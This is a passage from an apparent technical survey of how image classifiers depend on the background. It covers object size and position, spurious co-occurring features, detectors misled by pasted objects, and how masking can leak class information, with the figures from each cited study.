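In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to treating dependence on the background as a defect, as much of this research does. They argue that some objects are too small, blurred or hidden to identify without their surroundings, which are then good evidence. One of their examples is a dog that is recognisable mainly because its owners are in the picture. The background also helps identify fungi, because many species grow only in certain places. When they gave a fungus classifier only the cropped specimen, its accuracy fell from 47.6 to 45.0 percent.

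Suppressing the background for one kind of object can make a model worse at recognising others. The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adjusts CLIP so that its representation of a bird hardly changes with the background. The adjusted model was better at classifying birds, but its ability to recognise other objects and scenes fell drastically. This loss is acceptable if the model is used only for birds, but it makes the method unsuitable for a general classifier.

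Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. Water is a useful cue for ducks if they will nearly always be on water, but a harmful one if the classifier has to recognize ducks in farmyards. The BG-gap and the slope in ImageNet-OOC1k cannot be used to determine whether a cue is a shortcut, because both measure only what happens when the usual relation between object and background breaks.

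Janouskova and colleagues propose keeping both kinds of evidence but computing them separately. Zhu and colleagues had tried a version of this in 2017 by adding up the outputs of two AlexNets, one trained on whole pictures and one trained on a mixture of whole pictures and cropped objects. Accuracy rose from 58.2 to 65.6 percent when the object's box was given, and to 60.4 percent when an algorithm had to propose boxes. The newer method uses a detector that finds objects without knowing their classes and gives each a score $w$ for how much it resembles a complete object. A classifier then labels each crop and the full picture. The method keeps the crop with the highest product of $w$ and the classifier's confidence $p$, and chooses between that crop and the full picture:

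$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\hat y_{\text{crop}}&\text{if } w_{\text{crop}}\,p_{\text{crop}}>w_{\max}\,p_{\text{full}}\\ \hat y_{\text{full}}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest object score in the picture. Janouskova and colleagues tested this on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model, without retraining either:

| Test set | ConvNeXt: full | Crop | Combined | SigLIP2: full | Crop | Combined |
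|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and angles) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Hard ImageNet (strong background cues) | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

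The combined method does at least as well as using the full picture in every row for ConvNeXt and in all but the last for SigLIP2. Part of the improvement is unrelated to better handling of the background, because combining two predictions usually helps a little and cropping also enlarges the object. On ObjectNet, cropping each picture to its center raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5 percent, almost as high as the combined method. On ImageNet-A, the same crop reached only 13.8 percent, so the detector made a real difference there.

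The combination is also less robust than the crop classifier alone when the background is misleading. In Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog pictures, each breed has its own kind of background during training and a different one in the test. A ConvNeXt trained on the full pictures scored 37.9 percent and one trained on crops scored 94.3 percent, but combining the two gave 83.0 percent. A classifier that has learned the wrong background can be very confident, and the rule then selects the full picture.

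On Hard ImageNet, the detector often picks the wrong object, so the crop may not contain the labelled one. When Janouskova and colleagues told the detector which class to look for, the combined method did better than the full image alone, but a real classifier would not have that information.

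## Small and off-centre objects: Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

The composites in ImageNet-OOC1k varied the scene but kept each object at about half the picture's width or height. Most ImageNet photographs also show a large object, usually near the middle, because people tend to take pictures that way. A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore gets few examples of small objects near the edge. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured this bias and introduced Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a dataset for testing whether classifiers rely more on the background when the object is small or off-centre.

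### How large and how centred ImageNet objects are

Fatima and colleagues gave every ImageNet class two scores, based on the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. The centre score of class $c$ is

$$\text{centre}_c=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac1{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\big(1-\lVert I_i-O_{ij}\rVert_\infty\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of pictures in the class, $N_i$ the number of labelled objects in picture $i$, $I_i$ the centre of the picture and $O_{ij}$ the centre of object $j$. The distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. If we measure offsets as fractions of the picture's width and height, an object that sits 0.3 to the right of the centre and 0.1 below it scores 0.7.

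The size score is the average share of the picture that lies inside the object's box, with $h$ and $w$ for the box's height and width and $H$ and $W$ for the picture's:

$$\text{size}_c=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac1{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\frac{h_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{H_i\,W_i}$$

Most classes are highly centred. The average box fills about half the picture, but a box always includes some background, so the objects themselves fill somewhat less. "Toyshop" has the highest centre and size scores, "volleyball" has the lowest centre score, and "balance beam" has the lowest size score.

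Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured the centre bias in another way. They zoomed in and out at nine points in a three-by-three grid on each picture, and counted how often a ResNet-50 classified the picture correctly at each point. The centre did best on every dataset. Its lead over the worst point was about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but only 1 to 5 on the others, including ImageNet itself. Object size probably explains why these leads are so small despite the centre scores. When an object fills half the picture, a crop taken away from the centre still contains a good part of it.

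### Do classes with small objects rely more on the background?

Fatima and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet's validation images by inpainting and recorded how often a ConvNeXt still gave the right class. The model tended to be more accurate on these images for classes with smaller and less centred objects, but the correlation was weak. They expected a weak correlation because some classes are harder to recognise than others even when the object is visible.

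There are other reasons to expect a weak correlation. Accuracy on an empty scene depends on how distinctive the scene is as well as on how much the network relies on it. A thimble is small but can lie on almost any table, so its surroundings are little help in predicting the label. A large object can have very recognisable surroundings. Most classes are also highly centred, so the centre score doesn't vary much between them.

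The relation is clearer among classes with extreme background cues. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied 15 of these, including "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck" and "balance beam". Earlier work had examined the five internal features that contributed most to each class's logit in a ResNet-50, and for these 15 classes people had judged all five spurious. Moayeri and colleagues collected outlines of the objects and found that they were much smaller and less centred than those in RIVAL10, a set of more typical ImageNet classes such as birds and cars.

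They then removed each object by greying it out, greying out its bounding box or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With all three methods, a small vision transformer called DeiT still gave the original label more than half the time, several times as often as for the typical classes. Noise added to the background often reduced accuracy more than noise added to the object.

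Small size isn't the only possible cause. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central in their pictures, yet networks still rely on the background. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this is because dense foliage and baseball fields are easy to recognise. The classes compared also differ in many ways besides size.

Moayeri and colleagues found a plausible way for an object's size and position to make classifiers rely on the background. Classifiers usually receive a central crop of the photograph. In the typical classes this crop removes at most a quarter of an object, but in Hard ImageNet it sometimes removes the whole object, leaving only the background. The random crops used in training presumably do the same, so training would reward the network for predicting "snorkel" when the crop shows only water and a swimmer.

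Their Grad-CAM maps also overlapped less with the objects in Hard ImageNet. This is weaker evidence, because a coarse map can spill over the edges of a small object even when it is centred on it. (An experiment described under "Saliency maps when the background changes" found that attribution barely varied with object size.)

### How the test pictures are made

Comparisons between classes can't separate size from everything else, so Fatima and colleagues changed the size of the same objects. For each picture, they

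1. cut out the object's box,
2. used a segmentation model to find the object inside the box, erased it and filled the hole by inpainting,
3. resized the empty scene to 224 by 224 pixels,
4. resized the box to 56, 84 or 112 pixels square, and
5. pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own empty scene or on a random one.

This gives 12 groups of pictures. The boxes cover 1/16, 9/64 and 1/4 of the picture, all well below the ImageNet average. The networks receive the whole picture, so objects in the corner remain fully visible.

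The pasted part is a rectangle, so it includes a margin of the original background. This margin may blend into the object's own scene but can form a visible frame on a random one. Fatima and colleagues also tried pasting only the object, cut out along its outline, and accuracy was lower. They attribute this to poor outlines of small, thin objects such as insects, though losing the margin may have contributed.

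### Size matters more than position

The baseline network is a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random. It classifies 76.1 percent of ordinary validation images correctly. On the composites it scored:

| Object size | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
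| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 27 to 40 points, depending on the column, while moving it from the centre to the corner lowers it by at most 6. The two changes have no common unit, and the table understates the effect of position for large objects, because a large box in the corner is still closer to the middle than a small one. But the difference between the two effects is big enough that these problems hardly matter.

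Position had a larger effect on some other networks. Moving the smallest objects to the corner of their own scene lowered the accuracy of Hiera, a vision transformer, from 49.5 to 34.3 percent. Across the five further networks in the study, the move lowered accuracy by up to 16 points, while shrinking the object lowered it by at least 20 points for each network.

One possible cause of the corner effect is padding. A convolutional filter at the edge of a picture extends past it, so the network fills in the missing pixels, usually with zeros. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, tested this with Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. They pasted an object into a large scene and moved the frame around it, so that the object came closer to the edge of the frame while staying in the same place in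 the scene. With objects 40 pixels long in an 800-pixel frame, the detection rate was about 10 to 15 points lower even 75 pixels from the edge. With objects 144 pixels long, the loss was under 2 points even in the corner. They suggest this is because part of a large object always lies outside the area that padding affects.

Padding probably isn't the main cause in classifiers, though. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of composites from all 12 groups, its accuracy on the smallest objects on random backgrounds was 54.6 percent in the centre and 54.5 percent in the corner. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the padding, so too little training on objects in corners is the better explanation.

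### Data augmentation

Fatima and colleagues compared the baseline with a ResNet-50 trained on heavily augmented pictures, with random patches erased, pairs of pictures blended and pieces of one picture pasted into another. Ordinary accuracy rose from 76.1 to 80.3 percent, and accuracy on the smallest centred objects with their own background rose from 38.6 to 49.1 percent. But accuracy fell from 7.0 to 4.5 percent in the hardest group, which had the smallest objects in the corner of a random background. The drop was larger for bigger objects, from 27.4 to 20.0 percent at 84 pixels and from 46.6 to 36.4 percent at 112 pixels.

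Fatima and colleagues suggest that augmentation does not account for which features are spurious and may emphasise them. CutMix, the pasting step, could do this directly. It labels the mixed picture in proportion to area, so a network trained on a small square of one class pasted onto a picture of another learns to favour the larger picture's class. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the two smaller object sizes rose when the object was in the centre of a random background.

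Higher ordinary accuracy does not always come with this harm. Another ResNet-50 in the study had an ordinary accuracy of 80.2 percent and scored 6.8 percent in the hardest group and 55.6 percent on the largest corner objects with random backgrounds. The harm therefore seems to depend on the training recipe.

### Lost detail or a stronger pull from the background?

A small object could be hard to classify because shrinking it destroys detail. A box of 56 by 56 pixels holds 3,136 pixels, a quarter as many as a box of 112 by 112. The object could also be hard to classify because the rest of the picture has more influence.

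The second effect follows from the way a ResNet-50 computes its logits, by averaging over positions. Suppose the object covers a share $a$ of the positions. On average, each object position favours the right class over the background's class by $m_o$, and each background position favours the background's class by $m_b$. The right class wins only if

$$a\,m_o>(1-a)\,m_b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{m_o}{m_b}>\frac{1-a}{a}$$

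For an object that fills half the picture, the ratio only has to exceed 1. At 112 pixels it has to exceed 3, at 84 pixels about 6, and at 56 pixels 15. Real networks don't separate object and background this cleanly, but the calculation shows how the background could outweigh a smaller object even if the object is just as recognisable.

Comparing original and random backgrounds helps to separate the two explanations. At any given size, the pasted object has the same pixels on both, so lost detail can't account for the difference in accuracy. For centred objects, the baseline network's accuracy is 19 points lower on random backgrounds at 112 pixels, 28 points lower at 84 and 30 points lower at 56. The trend is clearer in relative terms. On random backgrounds, the network keeps 71 percent of its original-background accuracy at 112 pixels, 50 percent at 84 and 23 percent at 56, so the choice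 of background matters much more when the object is small.

The remaining drop, from 65.9 to 38.6 percent on the original backgrounds, may not be due only to lost detail, because an object's own background can also affect the classification. Sometimes the background supports the right class, which would hide some of the effect of lost detail. More often it supports another class, as Bersch and colleagues found with their empty scenes, so a small object can be misclassified because of its own background. Shrinking the objects on a plain background would have helped separate these effects, though plain fills also introduce biases.

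A variant of the dataset gives a cleaner comparison. Fatima and colleagues took objects from ten classes that networks rarely recognise from the background, mostly dog breeds, and backgrounds from classes that networks often recognise without the object, such as "snorkel", "volleyball" and "gondola". ConvNeXt, the strongest network in the study, correctly classified 79.8 percent of the 112-pixel corner objects on their own backgrounds, but 17.0 percent on the distinctive backgrounds. A living room does little to distinguish a Chihuahua from a papillon, so most of the accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds must come from the objects, which clearly keep enough detail to be recognised at this size.

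Some of those errors may be defensible, since a second volleyball that had no bounding box would still be in the scene. Fatima and colleagues checked the boxes with a separate detection model and concluded that such unboxed objects are negligible for most classes. Even so, a picture of a volleyball court with the ball removed contains other objects, such as players and a net.

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 helps show how much of the drop in accuracy could be due to lost detail. Before fine-tuning, this was the network with 80.2 percent ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning raised its score in the hardest group from 6.8 to 54.5 percent, so at least that final share of the 56-pixel objects still had enough detail to be recognised. Shrinking corner objects from 112 to 56 pixels on random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 49 points before fine-tuning and 21 points afterwards, so missing detail probably accounts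 for less than half of the original drop. The other 28 points can't all be attributed to the background, because fine-tuning also gave the network practice with small objects and may have taught it to look for pasted squares.

The fine-tuning pictures didn't need to be spread evenly across the groups. When only 20 percent of them came from the medium and hard groups, average accuracy on the hard groups (the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds) still rose from 16.5 to 57.6 percent. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced data to reduce reliance on spurious features, raised it only a little further, to 59.8 percent, and lowered accuracy on the easy groups by 2.4 points.

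Zooming in addresses both problems, since it enlarges the object and discards some of the background. Taesiri and colleagues made 324 versions of each ImageNet picture, using 36 scales at each of the nine points, and counted a picture as solved if a network classified any version correctly. The share solved rose from 75.8 to 96.8 percent for ResNet-50 and from 56.2 to 90.0 percent for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Guessing could reach 32.4 percent with 324 attempts. With only the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 still solved 94.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for guessing.

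These figures are upper limits, because knowing which version to trust requires the correct label. They still suggest that many ordinary errors come from how the picture is framed, and that even old networks can recognise most objects when the framing is right. However, removing background doesn't always help. Zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which did better with some background left in.

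### Widening the visible area around an object

Hard-Spurious-ImageNet changes the object's size, which changes the object's detail and the background's influence at the same time. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) kept the object unchanged and varied how much of its surroundings a network could see. The task was image retrieval, which meant matching an object in one photograph to another of the same category among about 845,000 objects in other photographs.

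The network turns a picture into a grid of features. Meivar and Avidan averaged the features inside the object's outline to get a descriptor, a list of numbers that represents the object, and looked up the most similar descriptor in the collection. They first greyed out everything except the object, then widened the visible area to 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 pixels around the outline, and finally showed the full picture. They always averaged over the original outline, so the surroundings could affect the descriptor only by changing the features inside that outline.

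Their main measure is the share of accuracy that remains when only the object is visible:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the object only}}{\text{accuracy with the full picture}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of searches whose top match has the right category. Across ten networks, retention ranged from 28 to 67 percent. It was much lower for small objects, as the results for the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the objects show:

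| Network | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (vision transformer) | 30% | 67% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 24% | 61% | 92% |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 22% | 49% | 90% |
| EVA-02-MIM (vision transformer) | 4% | 9% | 54% |
| **Average of all ten** | **20%** | **42%** | **80%** |

The object has the same pixels in both conditions, so lost detail can't directly explain these drops. It may still explain why they are so steep for small objects, which give the model less detail to use when the context is removed. A small object also covers few cells of the feature grid. Of two versions of SigLIP2, the one with the finer grid retained 55 percent and the other 50 percent.

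In one analysis, removing all context around the object turned 987 correct matches into wrong ones. Restoring 5 pixels of context reduced this only to 984. When a match failed, the object's descriptor had usually become more similar to the descriptors of objects on plain backgrounds. Kites, which people mostly photograph against the sky, accounted for a third of the wrong matches.

This suggests that the networks treated the grey fill as a background, which is the usual problem with masking. Meivar and Avidan therefore also pasted objects from another dataset into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey. Accuracy also fell outside retrieval. With a simple classifier trained on descriptors from full pictures, greying out the surroundings reduced DINOv2-G's accuracy from 91.7 to 60.5 percent.

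Meivar and Avidan acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish useful context from harmful reliance on it. But they were able to reduce the networks' reliance on context without making either network less accurate on full pictures. They trained a small add-on to make the descriptor from a narrow view resemble the one from a wide view, which raised EVA-02-MIM's retention from 27.8 to 43.6 percent and ViT-L's from 60.2 to 64.1 percent.

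## Pictures in which another object decides the label

The background of a photograph often contains other objects, some of which may belong to classes the classifier can predict. A neighbouring object can provide evidence for its own class and change the classifier's answer even when the labelled object is in full view. If the two objects usually appear together, the neighbour can also provide evidence for the labelled object's class, and the classifier may then predict an object that isn't in the picture.

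### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on each version. Unlike a whole-image classifier, a detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box its own class and score. At several positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair instead. It also sometimes no longer detected a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

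Some of these changes happen because the pasted object covers something. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels and scored from 0 to 1 how well the other boxes matched those in the original picture. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6 percent of positions. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5 percent. Most, but not all, of the large changes therefore involved some overlap.

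They looked for the cause in a picture of a partly visible cat, using a detector called YOLOv3:

1. In the full picture, the detector labelled the cat "zebra".
2. They blanked everything outside the cat's box. The label stayed "zebra".
3. They also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat. The label became "cat".
4. They filled the area outside the box with random noise. The label became "dog".

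Step 2 shows that the pixels inside the box were enough to produce the error, and step 3 shows that the non-cat pixels among them were responsible. Step 4 shows that pixels outside the box can also change the label. YOLOv3 predicts the class from a single cell of a late feature map, and that cell draws on an area larger than the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it causes most of the errors they found. Step 4 gives little evidence of how much the surroundings usually matter, because the test used only one picture and neither black surroundings nor noise resembles an ordinary photograph.

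Some of the effects are also specific to detectors. When two boxes overlap heavily, a detector usually discards the weaker one, a step that classifiers don't have. If a pasted object hides the stronger box, the weaker one can reappear, which may affect other boxes further away.

Renaming may not be the most common way for detectors to fail, either. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted single objects onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, while false detections fell by 33 to 61 percent. The new backgrounds contained no detectable objects, so there was less to mistake for something else. On the backgrounds that suited the object least, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any matching box fell by 22.5 percent, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 percent.

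An ordinary classifier always outputs a class, whereas a detector can leave an object out. If the surroundings weaken the classifier's evidence for the labelled object enough, it predicts another class instead.

### Misclassified pictures that came out right after blurring

In *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention*, Marcinek (2020) looked for photographs in which another object had decided the label. He rebuilt a method for making saliency maps from VGG-16, a CNN. The method traces a predicted class back through the network, switches off weakly responding positions near strong ones, and runs the picture again. The remaining responses form a map for that class. Marcinek added together the maps for the network's top five classes, treated everything outside the highlighted area as background, and blurred it.

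The experiment used 7,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 7,500 difficult ones from ImageNet-A. On the ordinary photographs, blurring the background lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the model's top five predictions. Blurring the highlighted area instead roughly halved it. Blur preserves colours and rough shapes, so the remaining accuracy doesn't all come from the background. On ImageNet-A, blurring the background didn't lower accuracy, and the strongest blur raised it slightly.

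Marcinek then went through the ImageNet-A pictures that the network got wrong at first and right after blurring. He found dozens of examples of each of two types:

- **The background is a class of its own.** One picture shows a golden retriever with a taxi filling much of the frame. The network's first five answers were "taxi", "school bus", "minivan", "minibus" and "pickup". After blurring, "golden retriever" came first, and three of the other four answers were also dog breeds.
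- **The background suggests something else.** The network's first answer for a picture of an ant was "nail". With the background blurred, it answered "barn spider", with "ant" second.

The ant example and some of the others count as successes only under the top-5 rule. The network first labeled one mongoose a "ballplayer", and after blurring its top label was "platypus", with "mongoose" third. Marcinek also chose these pictures because blurring had helped. The overall gain on ImageNet-A was small, so blurring either rarely helped or caused nearly as many errors as it fixed.

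The taxi picture also shows that the saliency map can mislead. The map combined the evidence for the five original answers, all of them vehicles, yet it marked the dog's head strongly and the taxi only weakly. Marcinek suggests that the method keeps compact clusters of strong responses and suppresses diffuse ones, such as those from a large taxi. The map helped find the dog, but someone who used it to explain the answer "taxi" would have looked in the wrong place.

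It is also debatable whether "taxi" was a mistake, since the picture contains both a taxi and the dog that happened to be labelled. The case is clearer when the classifier names an object that is not in the picture.

### Spurious ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected such cases into a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often accompanies the class but not the class itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The researchers call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to produce the class's label.

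To find these features, they took a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input and split the logit of each class into components:

$$S_c(x)=\sum_l \alpha^{(c)}_l(x)+\text{constant}$$

Each component captures one way in which the training pictures of a class differ from their average. For "hummingbird", one component was large in pictures with a bird feeder, which appears in about 15 percent of that class's training pictures. One person looked at the ten most promising components of every class, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then searched 9 million photographs for ones where a chosen component was large but the object named by the class was missing.

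They describe two kinds of error. In the first, the classifier applies a label to pictures outside the class, such as "freight car" to graffiti or "koala" to eucalyptus leaves. In the second, two classes share a feature, and the classifier chooses the one in which the feature is more common. Water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so it labels many fountains "fireboat". Both errors can occur together, as when the classifier labels a picture of a bee on a bird feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

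The score for a class is the area under the curve (AUC), which compares the classifier's confidence on two sets of pictures:

$$\text{AUC}_c=P\big(p_c(x^+)>p_c(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a random validation picture of class $c$ and $x^-$ is a random picture that shows only the accompanying feature. A score of 1 means that every picture with the object gets a higher confidence than every picture without it, and 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart. These are average scores over the 100 classes for three networks with different training data:

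| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, some of which are features that the smaller version leaves unlabelled, such as flags and bird feeders. A network trained on it can learn that a flag isn't a flagpole. The extra classes can also raise the score simply because a high logit for "flag" lowers the confidence in "flagpole", even if the flagpole logit stays the same. This effect can't explain most of the improvement, because the networks in the middle column have only the usual 1,000 classes and still do much better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

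A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many pictures. Suppose its confidence in "quill" is 0.99 for every picture with a quill and 0.8 for every picture of handwriting without one. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the classifier labels all the handwriting "quill". The ConvNeXt-L in the middle column had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it gave that label to more than 70 percent of the handwriting photographs. Its AUC for "puck" was 0.69, and it gave that label to all 75 photographs without a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because pucks are tiny or invisible in the training pictures, while hockey players are easy to see.

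The photographs also don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four classifiers mislabelled it. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a small test without this filter, using ten new photographs for each of three classes. The ResNet-50 they had used for the search labelled 6 of 10 feeders "hummingbird", 8 of 10 canal or building scenes "gondola" and 7 of 10 American flags "flagpole". These rates are high, but this network is only 57.4 percent accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

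The same test shows that the components contribute to the errors. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits, the numbers fell to 3, 4 and 0. The change raised the network's average AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points.

Vision-language models make similar errors. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a web-scale collection for pictures in which three of these models wrongly said they could see a given object. The search covered 380 kinds of object, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, and found more than 950,000 pictures in about 19,000 groups. Many groups have a clear connection to the object, such as fireboats for "water cannon" and natural waterfalls for "dam". Others are harder to explain, such as beads with no leopard pattern for "leopard". Pictures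 found with these models also misled seven others. An object detector, rather than a person, checked that the objects were absent, so the models may have been right about some of the 950,000 pictures.

### How the votes of the patches add up

Networks such as ResNet-50 end with global average pooling, which averages features over positions. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) skipped this step and applied the final layer to every cell of the last feature grid, which gives each cell its own logits. The network's logits are the average of these, so cells with strong logits affect the result more than cells with weak ones.

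When a network averages scores across grid cells, a large taxi can outweigh a small golden retriever. Suppose the dog covers 9 of 49 cells and the taxi covers the other 40. "Golden retriever" leads "taxi" by 8 in each dog cell, while "taxi" leads by 2 in each taxi cell. The dog's total lead is 72 and the taxi's is 80, so the answer is "taxi". If blurring halves the taxi's lead in each cell, its total drops to 40 and the answer becomes "golden retriever". VGG-16, the network in Marcinek's study, combines its cells through further layers instead of averaging them, so this sum isn't exact for VGG-16, but a large object can outweigh a small one in a similar way.

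Karjauv's results on ImageNet-A fit this account. A ResNet-50 classified 7.2 percent of the pictures correctly, but in 38.9 percent the right class scored highest in at least one cell. For MaxViT, which combines convolution with self-attention, the figures were 23.3 and 56.9 percent. Evidence for the right class was often present but lost in the averaging. The per-cell criterion is lenient, though, because the right class in any one of 49 cells is enough, even if that cell is not on the object.

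He also tested what a network learns when a picture contains several objects but has only one label. He made pictures with three to five geometric shapes and labelled each picture with one of its shapes at random. No network can predict the choice better than chance, so the best possible accuracy is about 26 percent, the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A small ResNet reached about that level. In 94 percent of its cells on the shapes, it predicted a shape that was really there, so its low accuracy came from the labels and not from a failure to recognise the objects.

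Karjauv looked for classes whose surroundings are enough to produce a vote. He filled in the bounding boxes of the labelled objects and counted the pictures in which at least one background cell still predicted the hidden class. The share was 96 to 98 percent for "basketball" in three networks, apparently because of the players and the court. It was the same for "bearskin", the tall fur hat worn by some soldiers, in two networks, apparently because of military uniforms. Karjauv picked these classes because they were extreme. Across all classes, the share was between 25 and 38 percent, depending on the network. One cell is far from a majority, so these figures don't give the share of pictures that the whole network would still classify as "basketball".

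The position of a vote doesn't always show where its evidence came from. In the two networks with self-attention, background cells voted for the object's class in about 90 percent of pictures when the object was visible, but in only 36 to 38 percent when it was covered. Many of those background votes must therefore have depended on the object. Wang and Lu found that evidence from the background spreads to other positions by the late layers. Here self-attention probably carried evidence the other way, from the object into the background.

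### When the mask gives the class away

In some classes, covering the object had the opposite effect. For "garden spider", the share of pictures in which a ResNet-50's background cells named the spider rose from 33.3 to 66.7 percent once the spider was hidden. Karjauv examined one of these pictures more closely:

| Picture | Votes of the cells on the web |
|---|---|
| Original | "Spider web" |
| Spider covered by a mask | Some change to "garden spider" |
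| Spider removed by inpainting | "Spider web" |
| Spider removed, same mask added | Some change to "garden spider" |

If the web alone had produced the votes for "garden spider", the third picture should have produced them too. The votes appeared only with the mask, even when there was no spider underneath, and changing the mask's colour made no difference. So a mask can create evidence for the class it is supposed to remove. Karjauv does not explain how. The masks were filled boxes, so this single picture doesn't show that the network recognised a spider's outline.

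Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested the effect of outlines more directly in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They covered objects with masks of exactly the same shape, such as a black sunglasses-shaped mask over a pair of sunglasses. For comparison, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which keeps the colour and the masked area the same but destroys the outline. Moving the pieces also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise even if the outline doesn't matter. They therefore also ran both versions with a third kind of masking, layer masking, which keeps the covered region out of the computation at every layer of the network.

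On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the broken ones, as we would expect if the ordinary masks revealed the class. The difference was especially clear for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines. Colour probably helped reveal the class too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Even a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with grey patches seemed to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

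Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this problem class information leakage and describe it with information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked picture. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ measures how much the masked picture reveals about the class. It has three parts:

$$I(x';C)=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{from the remaining pixels}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{from the mask}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

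An experimenter who covers an object wants to measure the first part. The correction is how much more someone who has the masked picture would learn about the class from the mask itself. If the fill is a flat colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask is already visible in the picture, so the correction is zero and the whole second part counts towards the result.

Rong and colleagues describe a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". Covering the object removes all of its pixels, but a classifier trained on the masked pictures can still reach perfect accuracy by checking which side the hole is on. In the equation, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit. They recommend fills that make the mask hard to detect. Their analysis concerns classifiers retrained on masked pictures, which can learn to infer the label from the holes. An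 ordinary classifier has not been trained this way, but the sunglasses example suggests that it can still recognise a familiar outline.

This limits what experimenters can conclude from blacking out an object. If the classifier still gives the right label, it may have used the background or the black shape. The black silhouettes in ImageNet-9 and the white ones used by Sehwag and colleagues both have this weakness. Masks can also hide a real dependence on the background. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the network often labelled a blacked-out prairie grouse a "black grouse", which was wrong even if the background indicated the right bird. Because the error can go either way, experimenters can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided the problem in Spurious ImageNet by using photographs that never contained the object.

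## Classifying an image from a few border pixels
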